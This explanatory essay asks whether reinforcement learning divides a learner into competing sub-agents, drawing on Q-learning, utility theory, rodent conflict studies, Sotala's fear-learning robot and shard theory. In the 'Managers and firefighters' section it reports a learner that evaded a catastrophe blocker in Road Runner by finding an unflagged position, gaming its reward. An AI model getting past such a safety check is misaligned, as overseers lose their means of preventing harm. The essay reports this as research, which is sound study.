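# Would reinforcement learning produce competing sub-agents, and would the result be a coherent agent?

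## What it would mean for one learner to contain several agents

In reinforcement learning, behaviour followed by reward becomes more likely in similar situations. Animals learn about food and danger this way, and engineers use the same principle to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The learner picks up its habits, fears and preferences at different times and for different reasons. These might combine into one set of priorities, or they might form sub-agents, parts that each have their own standard of success and pursue it even when that harms the whole. Decision theorists usually describe an agent by a single utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number, and it isn't obvious that a learner divided into sub-agents has one.

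Illescas-Huerta, Hernández-Ortiz and Sotres-Bayon (2026), in *Top-down corticostriatal control of adaptive restraint during motivational conflict*, trained hungry rats to cross a metal grid for food. A light signalled food, and white noise signalled a shock. When the light came on alone, the rats went for the food promptly. When the light and noise came together, they froze, hesitated and took longer to reach the food lever, even though the experimenters gave no shocks during the test. We might say that one part of the rat wanted the food and another part wanted to stay away. This could describe what is inside the rat, or it could be only a figure of speech, since a single system that weighed food against pain would also hesitate.

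### Reward, policy and the Q-function

In the standard theory, at each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook defines the agent's aim as maximizing the expected total of future reward. Future rewards are usually discounted, so that a reward k steps ahead counts γ^(k−1) times as much as the same reward on the next step, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a food pellet three steps away is worth 0.81 of a pellet one step away.

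The Q-function estimates how much total future reward, discounted in this way, follows from taking a given action in a given state. An agent with an accurate Q-function needs no further planning: it compares the numbers for the actions open to it and takes the highest. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, analysed a simple way to learn these numbers from experience. After each step the agent revises one of them:

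Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here, s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received, and s′ is the state it reached. The term max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest current estimate among the actions b available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence in the brackets.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a rat's estimate for stepping onto the grid is 5, a shock counts as −10, and the best estimate once it is on the grid, with food in reach, is 8. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bracket comes to −10 + 7.2 = −2.8, and the estimate drops from 5 to 4.22. If staying put is worth 0 and nothing else changes, ten such shocks bring the estimate for crossing just below zero, and the rat stays put. The calculation combines food and pain into one number, with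 no separate parts for hunger and fear.

### The default case for a single set of values

One Q-function is enough for optimal behavior in any problem that has finitely many states, actions and rewards, and in which the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The textbook chapter explains that in any such problem, at least one policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Several policies may tie for best, but they all share the same optimal Q-function, and an agent that always takes a highest-valued action under it behaves optimally.

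One of the chapter's examples is a battery-powered robot that collects empty soda cans. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. The optimal calculation assigns one number to each of these three actions, and the robot takes the action with the largest number. The calculation doesn't contain separate drives that compete, although an onlooker might say that the robot's appetite for cans was struggling with its fear of running out of power.

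A learner like this is a monolithic agent, meaning it learns one value function or policy for everything it does. An agent with several needs can still be monolithic. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) notes that the usual method is to combine the needs into one reward.

So nothing in the task forces inner conflict, because a single Q-function is enough for the best behaviour. This doesn't show that training will produce one, or that a learner made of several parts would do worse, since the parts might jointly make the same optimal choices. But anyone who expects a learner to divide has to say which of the argument's assumptions fails.

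### Utility functions and the four conditions

A Q-function takes the reward as given. A utility function starts from the other end, with what the agent prefers. The things it ranks are prospects, which Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines as probability distributions over final outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent ranks prospects by their expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes, if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate them with snacks:

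- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, it likes an apple at least as much as chocolate.
- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between banana and chocolate, whatever the weight of the coin.
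- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, then at some odds a gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

The resulting function is unique except for its zero point and its unit of measurement.

Gustafsson's opening story shows what can go wrong without transitivity. An academic prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean offers one swap after another, the academic pays $20 for each, and after three swaps the academic holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. That is a dominated strategy, a course of action worse, by the agent's own preferences, than another that was available. (An academic who saw the whole sequence coming could avoid this particular trap, but Gustafsson constructs others that work even against foresight.)

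"Coherence" can therefore have a strong sense, in which an agent's choices fit one utility function, or a weak sense, in which it never follows a dominated strategy. The difference matters most when the agent's preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pair of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

An agent's preferences can also fit a utility function without fitting an ordinary step-by-step reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences must meet a fifth condition if a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience is to capture them. When the same experience is added to the start of two different histories, the strength of the agent's preference between them may change only by a discount factor fixed for that experience. An agent that met the first four conditions but failed this one would still be coherent in the strong sense, although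 no such reward would capture its preferences.

### Where division could enter

Real learners differ from the ideal problem in at least five ways, and each difference could allow parts of a learner to pursue different goals.

The first shortage is capacity. Backgammon has about 10^20 states, and the textbook estimates that solving it exactly would take thousands of years of computing. Programs approximate instead, and they become most accurate in the situations they practise most. TD-Gammon, an exceptionally skilled backgammon program, may choose badly in a large fraction of all possible positions because those positions never arise in games against experts. Such a learner may form habits in one set of situations that are never reconciled with the habits it forms in another. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof does not rule this out, because it covers only a look-up table with a separate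 entry for every state and action.

An agent's experience is also limited, whereas the proof requires it to try every action in every state infinitely often. The imaginary rat above stops crossing once its estimate for crossing falls below zero, so it never finds out that the shocks have ended. A robot that learned fears could get stuck in the same way.

Credit assignment is the process that determines which earlier computations a reward strengthens. This is simple in a look-up table, because the update changes a single entry. In a neural network, the same connections serve many situations, and some training methods strengthen every action in a successful episode, including useless ones. Rewards can therefore strengthen a habit that did not help produce them.

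The proof also assumes a fixed world, in which taking the same action in the same state always has the same odds of each result. When the world changes, the learner keeps its old estimates wherever it hasn't rechecked them, and these contradict its newer estimates.

Finally, a learner may have more than one reward channel, and there is evidence for this from brains. Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, found that dopamine, the chemical messenger most models treat as the brain's reward signal, does not encode reward value in one region, the tail of the striatum. Its activity there rises with the novelty and intensity of a stimulus. Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, then put thirsty mice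 in an arena with water at a distance and an object that charged noisily whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line. Dopamine in the tail region surged when the object charged but did not respond to water, while dopamine in a neighbouring region did. Two teaching signals could train two sets of habits to different standards, so this gap comes closest to providing a mechanism for dividing one learner into several agents.

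Even so, a gap only makes it possible for a learner to contain several agents. A learner with too little capacity and practice may still be a single agent with bad estimates.

### Four tests for a sub-agent

Some vocabulary helps to tell the two apart. A sub-policy is a part of an agent that by itself would select actions in some range of situations, and arbitration is the procedure that turns the proposals of several sub-policies into one action. A sub-policy earns the name of sub-agent if it passes four tests:

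1. It has its own standard of success, something it brings about or maintains that differs from the reward of the whole.
2. It reaches that standard by varied means, so that if something blocks one route, it takes another.
3. It persists when the whole agent loses by it.
4. Someone could remove it and the other parts would go on working.

The first two tests check for agency in the ordinary sense of acting towards an objective, which is how *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from habit. The other two check for separateness. Without them, a "sub-agent" might just be the whole agent in a certain state.

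A reflex does not qualify as a sub-agent because it has only one response. An eye blinks at a puff of air, but if somebody holds the eyelid open, the reflex has no other way to protect the eye. A module is a separable part of a network or program, and it may have no goal, as with a removable circuit that only locates food by smell. A fear of the grid would look like a sub-agent if it led the rat to find a way round, to cover the bars with bedding when there was no way round, and to stay in its nest even while starving, and if a surgeon could remove the fear without affecting appetite or memory.

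The mice in the monster experiment partly meet the test for containing several agents. The dopamine signal in the tail region follows threat rather than water, which suggests a separate standard. The mice gave up water to avoid an object that never hurt them. When Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the region, the mice collected more water with the monster present and foraged normally without it. But they still hurried back to the shelter once the monster had charged, so some avoidance remained. There is also little evidence that the mice used varied means to avoid the monster. They at first fled when it charged and later turned back before reaching the line, but both are forms of retreat, and the arena offered little else to try.

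The rat experiment shows how the removal test could mistake the loss of arbitration for the loss of a sub-agent. When Illescas-Huerta and colleagues silenced the prelimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the rats behaved on light-and-noise trials as they did with the light alone, as if a fearful sub-agent had been removed. But they still froze at a threat sound on its own, and they still pressed a lever for food and ate normal amounts. The learned fear remained, but it no longer restrained food-seeking when the two conflicted. The experimenters think the region integrates the competing signals. If so, silencing it disabled part of the arbitration and left both the fear and the food-seeking intact.

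### Describing a committee and finding one

An animal's behaviour can nearly always be described as the work of a committee, whether or not the mechanism producing it is a committee. If the rat's reward is split into a food part and a shock part, the Q-function for any given policy splits exactly as well, because the expected total reward is the sum of the expected totals of its parts. This gives Q = Q_food + Q_shock. Any rat with a single Q-function can therefore also be described as a pair of evaluators whose scores are added together, and the two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation.

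Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock the goal of rolling downhill. Watching behaviour also doesn't reveal which reward lies behind it, since a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. They conclude that whether something is an agent depends on prior choices, including where to draw its boundary and what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal. On this view, we can't say how many agents a rat contains until we have made those choices.

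Some choices of frame can still be better than others. Abel and colleagues point to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion of treating a system as an agent when doing so is useful, which could mean judging a frame by how well it predicts. They also note that observing behaviour without intervening is not enough to determine the reward, and blocking a route or removing a part is an intervention.

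Writers on sub-agents make claims of differing strength. In an Alignment Forum entry, Kaj Sotala allows that the "parts" of a mind may be passive sets of beliefs that one system uses in turn. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the stronger hypothesis that higher-level agents consist of interacting sub-agents, each with its own preferences, behaviours and learning dynamics.

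Visible hesitation doesn't show whether an animal has competing parts or a single evaluator. Rodents at a choice point move back and forth, which *Conflict Test Battery for Studying the Act of Facing Threats* treats as competition between an approach system and an avoidance system. But *Characterizing Different Strategies for Resolving Approach-Avoidance Conflict* points out that animals that face the same conflict repeatedly also develop strategies that keep the benefits high and the costs low, as a single evaluator would. A better test would look for something that only one account predicts. If the mice have a separate threat part, for instance, its response to the monster's charge should be equally strong however thirsty the mouse is, whereas a single combined value for going forward should change with thirst.

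## The thought experiment of a robot that learns fears

Kaj Sotala's *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019) explores whether a learner needs several agents inside it by designing an imaginary household robot and seeing which parts turn out to be useful. Internal Family Systems is a school of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts, some of which hold painful memories while others shield the person from them. Sotala designed the robot to show that parts like these "might easily emerge from basic machine learning principles", but he doesn't claim that its details match a human brain.

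### A memory for danger

The robot learns by trial and error in a real house, where a single error can wreck it. If it runs on a neural network, it may also forget its narrow escapes. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) explain in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that the network keeps training on the agent's experience, which contains hardly any disasters once the agent has learned to avoid them. Later updates overwrite what the network had learned about disasters, and the agent starts making the same mistakes again.

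Their simplest demonstration is a game in which a player steps up or down a slope each turn. The reward each turn equals the player's height, between 0 and 1, but a player who steps past the top falls off and the round ends. The best policy is to climb most of the way and stay near that height. A network trained to estimate the Q-function soon learns to do this, but with further training it starts stepping up from every position, and the player falls off.

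Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model. Whenever the agent meets a catastrophe, the program stores the last few states before it in a permanent list of danger states, and it stores the earlier states of that round in a list of safe ones. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both lists. Its output F(s) is the probability that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The program then subtracts the fear from the value that the Q-function learns to predict (the formula leaves out discounting):

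target for Q(s, a) = r + max_b Q(s′, b) − λ · F(s′)

The fear factor λ sets how much the fear counts. In the slope game it was 40, so a 10% chance of falling took 4 points from the player, as much as the player could earn in four turns at the very top. Every learner with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. The fear has to start early enough to be useful. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, some learners came to fear only the last five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to save it. The method also didn't always prevent deaths. In the Atari game Seaquest, the learner with a fear model scored more points than the ordinary one but died about as often. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) again examines how useful fear is to a reinforcement learner.

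In these experiments the researchers told the program what counted as a catastrophe, such as each lost life. A household robot will meet disasters that nobody listed, so Sotala gives it distress sensors that register physical damage or a low battery. When the distress passes a threshold, the robot stops its other tasks to escape, and it saves a memory of the situation and what led up to it. Afterwards it replays the memory to train a fear model, which can generalise from one hot stove to other stoves but can also generalise too far. For example, researchers once made a loud noise whenever a baby called Little Albert saw a laboratory rat, and he came to fear furry things in general.

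### Managers and firefighters

A fear triggered by the sight of danger may come too late if the danger can move. In Sotala's example, a crowd of protesters angry about unemployment caused by machines might attack the robot with flamethrowers. The fear model learns to recognise their signs, but by the time the robot sees one, it is already in trouble. The design therefore includes a program that pairs each fear model with a manager, which learns which situations would trigger the fear and blocks actions that lead to them. In this example, the manager learns to keep the robot away from the protesters' headquarters.

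Something like the manager has already been built. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a learner play Atari games for about four and a half hours and block every move that would cause a catastrophe. In Pong, for instance, a catastrophe meant the paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. They then trained a separate network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over. In Pong and Space Invaders, the learners caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

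An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker did much worse, and its failure is the closest these experiments come to a conflict between two parts. The learner could score more by dying at the right moment, because it then replayed the first level, which it was good at. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames the learner found another way: it ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the coyote, and the blocker did not classify the position as dangerous. The learner needed no notion of an opponent to get past the blocker, because random exploration found the gap and the extra points reinforced the behaviour.

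Sotala's managers train on the output of a fear model, whereas the blocker trains on a person's decisions. The design also includes firefighters, which are routines that take over once a fear is triggered and do whatever makes it stop.

### A lottery for control

The parts affect one another only through a shared workspace, an idea that Sotala borrows from a theory of human consciousness. The workspace holds one item at a time, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to make breakfast. At each step the parts vote for items, and a lottery picks one with probability proportional to its votes. If an intention stays in the workspace for several steps in a row, the robot carries it out. A fear model gets more votes the more strongly it fires. A planner proposes whatever it expects to bring the most reward, but it has only a few votes.

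Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intention must win three draws in a row, and that breakfast has 6 votes while a fear of the stove has 4. Breakfast wins each draw with probability 0.6, and all three in a given set with probability 0.6³ ≈ 0.22. If the fear's votes rise to 8, breakfast has 6 votes out of 14, and the probability of winning all three drops to (6/14)³ ≈ 0.08. A drop of less than a third in breakfast's share of the vote therefore reduces its chance of winning all three draws by nearly two-thirds.

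Even so, the fear cannot completely block breakfast, because breakfast will eventually win three draws in a row unless the robot does something else first. If the fear's votes go to an intention to leave the kitchen, breakfast gets its three straight wins first about 73% of the time when the fear has 4 votes and about 33% when it has 8.

### How the robot would go wrong

Managers and firefighters succeed when the fear is inactive, but a robot can suppress a fear without becoming any safer. Sotala attributes the worst failures to this mismatch. They are examples of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once something optimises it.

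The fear model has to respond to imagined scenes as well as real ones, or the robot could not plan around danger. So just thinking about the protesters' headquarters triggers the fear. A manager can prevent this by keeping the thought out of the workspace, but then the robot cannot think clearly about a place it may badly need to think about. A firefighter can stop a fear by filling the workspace with something absorbing, but this does nothing about the danger.

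Two fears can also make the robot repeat a cycle. In Sotala's example, the robot flees the stove, and a firefighter calms it with pictures of beautiful naked robots. This triggers a second fear, of never getting anything done, which a second firefighter calms with more of the same pictures. Once the fear of the stove fades, the first firefighter switches off and its votes disappear. The second fear then wins, and the robot rushes back to make breakfast and encounters the stove again.

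Parts can form alliances without being able to detect one another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a curious part gives 3 votes to poking the stove, the planner gives 2 to cooking dinner, and a manager has 3 to cast for anything that prevents the poking. If the manager votes for daydreaming, poking is the first action to win three draws in a row about 43% of the time. If it votes for dinner with the planner, the figure falls to about 22%, because five votes for one action are more likely to produce three wins in a row than the same votes split between two. Reinforcement would therefore teach the manager to support cooking, even though its only aim is to prevent the poking.

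The last part is a narrator, which records what the robot has done and explains it to others. It has access to the intentions that reached the workspace and the actions that followed, but not to the votes, so it reports a single self. If a manager keeps steering the robot away from some task, the narrator may record only that the robot is forgetful. Sotala suggests that when a person's behaviour conflicts badly enough, the narrator may switch to a story about several selves because that story fits better. A learner's own account is therefore weak evidence about its structure, whether it describes one self or several.

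### What the designer installs

The robot does a great deal of learning, but most of the divisions between its parts are there before the learning starts.

| Part | What the designer installs | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| Distress sensors | The sensors and the threshold for a catastrophe | Nothing |
| Fear model | The protected memory and the replay that trains on it | Which scenes come before a catastrophe |
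| Manager | The program that creates managers, and their standard of success | What to block and what to support |
| Firefighter | The routine, and its standard of success | What silences a fear |
| Planner | Its small number of votes | What brings reward |
| Workspace | The lottery and the rule for acting | Nothing |
| Narrator | The narrator itself | A history of the robot's actions |

The thought experiment therefore shows that a division into sub-agents could be useful, and that the sub-agents could learn their jobs within a design that provides for them. It does not show that plain reward learning would create the division, which is what shard theory claims. Sotala concedes that managers are in theory unnecessary. Given enough time, standard reinforcement learning should learn which situations trigger the fear, and a dedicated part only speeds this up. In humans, evolution could have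 produced such a design, and he suggests that it did, so that people would not forget what had nearly killed them.

Standard learning did worse in the experiments than this concession suggests. Saunders and colleagues also trained learners that had no blocker but received a large penalty for each catastrophe, and these never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong the cause was forgetting. Even after a learner had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The network attempted about 8 catastrophes per 100 games with learning on, and none when the researchers switched learning off and made it always take its top-rated move.

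So a plain learner may need help, but the help does not have to be an agent. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues only adjusts the targets of a single Q-function, so the result is close to a monolithic agent with a better memory. By the tests in the previous section, the fear model is a module, because its only response is to output a number. The blocker comes closer to being a sub-agent. It has its own standard, it overrides the learner even when that loses points, and the researchers could detach it and attach it to other learners. In Pong it even restrained a learner that they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. But it can only replace a forbidden move with a permitted one. A manager as Sotala describes it would pass all four tests, since it can block an action, suppress a thought or join an alliance. The two systems he drew on are much better evidence for a separate memory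 for danger than for separate agents.

Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward a learner can lose to a fear of this kind. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, a learner that behaves optimally under the fear loses at most λε in average reward. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. The guarantee is weaker where rewards lie close to dangers. A hungry rat that must cross an electrified grid to eat has to spend much of its time in danger, so the bound allows for a fear that makes it miss a lot of food.

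### Whether the parts are needed

The same behaviours can be explained more simply, without parts. Some experiences are so painful that anything that keeps them out of mind brings relief, and relief reinforces whatever came just before it. Depending on what a person happened to try, they may learn to plan far ahead, to change the subject or to drink. This accounts for what managers and firefighters do, and it avoids explaining one agent by several smaller ones, whose own pursuit of goals would then need an explanation. A compromise would keep a few standard circuits that everybody has, such as one for signalling distress and one for criticism, with experience determining what triggers each.

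Those who favour describing a mind as made of parts can reply that this lets them predict how its behaviours interact. Managers try to prevent the loss of control that firefighters cause, so each provokes the other, and a person can treat disgrace as a disaster yet repeatedly do what brings it on. Similarly, a parliament passes one law at a time and is in a sense a single agent, but modelling its members is the better way to forecast its votes.

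This reply shows that parts are convenient to posit, but not that they exist. Ordinary reinforcement also produces a drinker who dreads disgrace, because drinking brings relief at once and disgrace only later. The two accounts differ more in what they predict when the usual source of relief is unavailable. Separately trained habits should produce only responses that have brought relief before, or similar ones, whereas a part that pursues silence as a goal should sometimes find a new way to achieve it on the first attempt. We can't learn from the imaginary robot which of these happens in people.

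So far, the therapy cannot do so either. When Sotala wrote, he noted the conspicuous lack of peer-reviewed evidence for Internal Family Systems. Five years later, Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, still counted only three supportive studies, although more than 45,000 therapists in one online directory mentioned using the method. They also warned that encouraging patients to split themselves into parts might harm people with psychosis. Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) have since reported a randomised trial of a group version for post-traumatic stress disorder, in *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*. The trial showed that the programme was feasible and acceptable to patients, which does not establish that it works.

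The newest study, *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems* (Ally, Veltz and colleagues, 2026), followed 30 patients through the same programme. Their symptoms fell by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, but the study had no control group, and Ally and colleagues say the improvement cannot be credited to the treatment. Even a large, successful trial would not settle whether the mind has parts, because a patient might benefit from treating a fear as a frightened character whether or not anything in the brain corresponds to that character. The study measured things like self-compassion and self-critical brooding, neither of which requires a mind with parts.

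### How the parts could act coherently

If a mind consisted of parts with different goals, it would be puzzling that most people manage their lives fairly well. Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* addresses this puzzle. It counts an agent as coherent if the agent switches to a better strategy for its goals on becoming aware of one. This is close to the weak sense of coherence, never following a dominated strategy, but it covers only the better strategies that the agent knows about. People often meet this standard. For example, someone who learns that they could finish their chores sooner in a different order will usually change the order.

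The harder cases involve protectors, the therapy's common name for managers and firefighters. Sotala imagines a man called Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to refuse a request. One protector makes him agree to everything. As an adult he takes on too much, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. Some of them reach him anyway, so a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse to refuse. Nobody would design this arrangement, but each protector repairs some of the damage done by the previous one, and together they roughly work. They can fail when Eric's surroundings change, or when he is under so much stress that one protector sets off the next and he cannot plan.

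A mind can also undo the protections it has built up. According to Sotala, painful memories keep returning to consciousness partly so that the person can reassess them. If Eric comes to see that refusing a request is no longer dangerous, his protectors can relax. The imaginary robot would need a similar way to reassess its fears, because its list of danger states never shrinks and its managers steer it away from situations that could show a fear is out of date.

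To explain choices from moment to moment, Sotala draws on a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Different brain systems submit bids for different actions, and the strongest bid suppresses the rest. A bid reflects the probability the system assigns to its action being best, and the brain gives more weight to systems with more important concerns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diner's hunger system assigns a 90% probability to eating being best and has a weight of 1, while a threat system assigns only a 20% probability to running being best but has a weight of 10. The bids are 0.9 and 2, so the diner runs. Multiplying probability by importance resembles calculating expected utility, although no part of the brain performs the whole calculation.

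The resemblance depends on how arbitration works. If the strongest bid always wins and the weights reflect one consistent ranking of outcomes, the diner's choices fit a single utility function. The robot chooses by lottery, which breaks this pattern. With 6 votes for breakfast and 4 for leaving the kitchen, an agent that preferred breakfast would make it every time, but the robot makes it 73% of the time and leaves the other 27%, even though the options are the same each time.

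Sotala uses the same model to explain akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. For example, a man keeps checking his phone when bored, although he believes letting his mind wander would do him more good. According to Sotala, only some of the man's systems hold this belief. Checking the phone has rewarded him many times, while the benefits of a wandering mind are slower and less certain, so the system as a whole still favours the phone. He will change when the new habit looks clearly better overall, no heavily weighted protector opposes it, and his life has enough slack to try it.

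This account may explain too much. If whatever a person does counts as the judgement of the whole system, then nobody ever acts against their better judgement, and no behaviour could count as incoherent. The account needs a way to measure the weights other than by which action won. Sotala partly provides this by citing experiments in which long practice and stress shifted control from deliberate choice to habit. From these we can predict that the man will reach for his phone more often in a stressful week, and more often the longer he has had the habit. But a single learner with one fast and one slow way of choosing would do the same.

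## Arguments that training by itself would divide a learner

Sotala's robot has managers and firefighters because its designer put them there. Other writers argue that ordinary training would divide a learner without anyone planning it. Some base this on how rewards strengthen habits, and others on the limited size and speed of any brain or computer. Some of these arguments support the claim that parts with their own goals would form, while others support only the claim that modules would form, which are much easier to produce.

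### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in a 2022 essay on the Alignment Forum. A shard is a set of influences on decisions that grew out of similar past rewards and become active in similar situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives friendship as an example. Seeing a friend smile activates a person's reward circuits, and credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The essay is about people, but *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same ideas to artificial reinforcement learners.

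Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the cortex starts out nearly blank. Genes set its broad layout and how it learns, but the detailed connections begin more or less at random. The second is that the brain learns to predict its next sensory input, which gives it a model of the world. The third is that it does reinforcement learning, using innate reward circuits such as one that responds to sugar.

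The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the cortex starts out blank. If every brain forms its concept of death in a different place, genes can't specify wiring that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. People must therefore learn most of what they value. However, twin studies find that even political attitudes are partly heritable. Defenders of the theory can reply that genes may affect how fast a brain region learns, or how strongly a person reacts to a fright, without specifying any opinion. Still, to the extent that genes shape what people value, less of any inner division can be due to learning.

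The essay's main example is a baby who learns to want juice:

1. The baby waves her arms about and happens to get juice into her mouth. The sugar triggers a built-in reward, which strengthens whatever her brain was doing just before. After some repetitions she has a reflex: when she sees juice in front of her, she grabs it and drinks.
2. Later she has a rough model of the room, which includes some juice behind her. She happens to turn round, she sees the juice, and the reflex does the rest. The reward strengthens turning round in situations where her model places juice behind her.
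3. The same thing happens with other ways of getting to juice. Her habits now respond to where she believes the juice is, and she no longer has to see it. Together these habits make up a juice-shard.
4. Once she can plan, she uses the world model to predict where different courses of action would lead. The juice-shard makes her more likely to carry out a plan that leads to juice. Pope and Turner call this bidding.

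The juice-shard bids for juice rather than reward itself, because the world model contained juice when the rewards arrived. It would not bid for a plan to stimulate the reward circuits directly. Plain reward learning could therefore produce a part whose standard of success differs from the reward that trained it.

All the shards use the same world model, so they can support the same plan. For example, the juice-shard might bid 5 for drinking the juice alone and 4 for sharing it with a friend, while a friendship-shard might bid 3 for sharing and 4 for leaving the juice and going straight to the friend. If the brain adds up the bids, sharing has the highest total, 7, although it is neither shard's highest bid.

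According to the theory, the training that forms shards also teaches the learner to reconcile them. A baby who crawls halfway to the juice, turns back towards a toy and then turns round again gets neither. She is rewarded only when she finishes something, so the reward strengthens whatever kept her on one course. Over time she learns a planner that takes bids from several shards and commits to one plan.

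How well the planner reconciles two shards should depend on how often they have been active together. If they are often active together, their clashes will often reduce the learner's reward, and training will reduce the conflict. If they are seldom active together, the planner gets little practice at combining them, and the conflict can remain until a new situation triggers both. Shard theory should therefore predict the worst inner conflicts in unfamiliar combinations of familiar situations. A learner that kept wavering over a choice it had practised thousands of times, even though wavering clearly reduced its reward, would be evidence against this account.

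The theory doesn't explain how "bidding" works. A habit of grabbing juice makes grabbing more likely, but this alone doesn't show how a learner could use the habit to evaluate a plan for tomorrow afternoon. Something has to turn old habits into judgements about imagined futures, and the theory was meant to explain this step from simple reflexes to goal-directed behaviour. Pope and Turner also didn't define a shard mathematically, so it isn't clear how to count the shards in a brain or a network.

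Another criticism is that values may be learned less locally than shard theory suggests. *shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, the learning of associations between cues and rewards. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may change values in many contexts at once. For example, someone who reads that a brand of juice is contaminated may immediately avoid it in the kitchen, at work and at parties, without a bad experience in any of them. The more often this happens, the less reason there is to expect separate shards for separate contexts.

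A well-developed juice-shard would come close to being a sub-agent. It has its own standard and can meet it in various ways, though only through a planner it shares with every other shard. Whether it persists at the whole agent's expense depends on how much the planner has learned to overrule it. Among the arguments that don't assume someone built in the sub-agents, this one comes closest to deriving them from reward learning alone.

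### Too little time to decide

Ryan Kidd's *Selection processes for subagents* (2022) lists five processes by which training might favour a network with several agents inside it. Kidd presents them as rough thoughts and does not consider it settled that the human brain has sub-agents, but does say what each process would need and suggests how to test some of them.

One process depends on time pressure. An animal meets a predator and must either fight or flee, but it doesn't yet know how strong or fast the predator is. Suppose the predator will attack in 0.5 seconds, the animal will learn the predator's strength after 0.3 seconds, and planning either response takes 0.4 seconds. Waiting for the information before planning would take 0.7 seconds, and making the two plans one after the other would take 0.8 seconds, so both are too slow. But if two planners work side by side, both plans are ready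 after 0.4 seconds, and the animal can use whichever one fits.

This process requires that the animal learn the decisive fact late and that the plans have little in common, since otherwise the animal could do most of the planning before learning the fact. Each plan must also be hard enough to require a search through alternatives. If a stock response would do, the brain would need two reflexes rather than two planners. Time must also be short, since an animal with more time could use one planner twice.

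Kidd proposes a test in which a neural network, which processes information in a series of layers, plays a game. The network sees nearly everything relevant at the start and must condense its conclusions into the second-to-last layer. Only the last layer receives a random fact that strongly affects which move is best. If the process is strong, the second-to-last layer should contain a separate ready-made policy for each possible value of the fact, and the last layer should act as a gate that picks one. Kidd also expects the network to contain duplicate copies of its planning machinery, assuming that it can't use one copy from two places. Finding no separate policies would count against the process, at least in a network with only one layer left after the fact arrives.

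A positive result would be harder to interpret, because a network could store two ready-made answers without having two planners. Researchers would need to disable one half and see whether the other could still work out a good response to a new position. Even if it could, both planners would have the same goal. In Kidd's example, both serve to keep the animal alive, and neither gains from fleeing a predator that turns out to be weak. Kidd thinks that sub-agents with different utility functions could share one world model, but time pressure alone gives no reason for their utilities to differ, so by the report's four tests it leads to modules.

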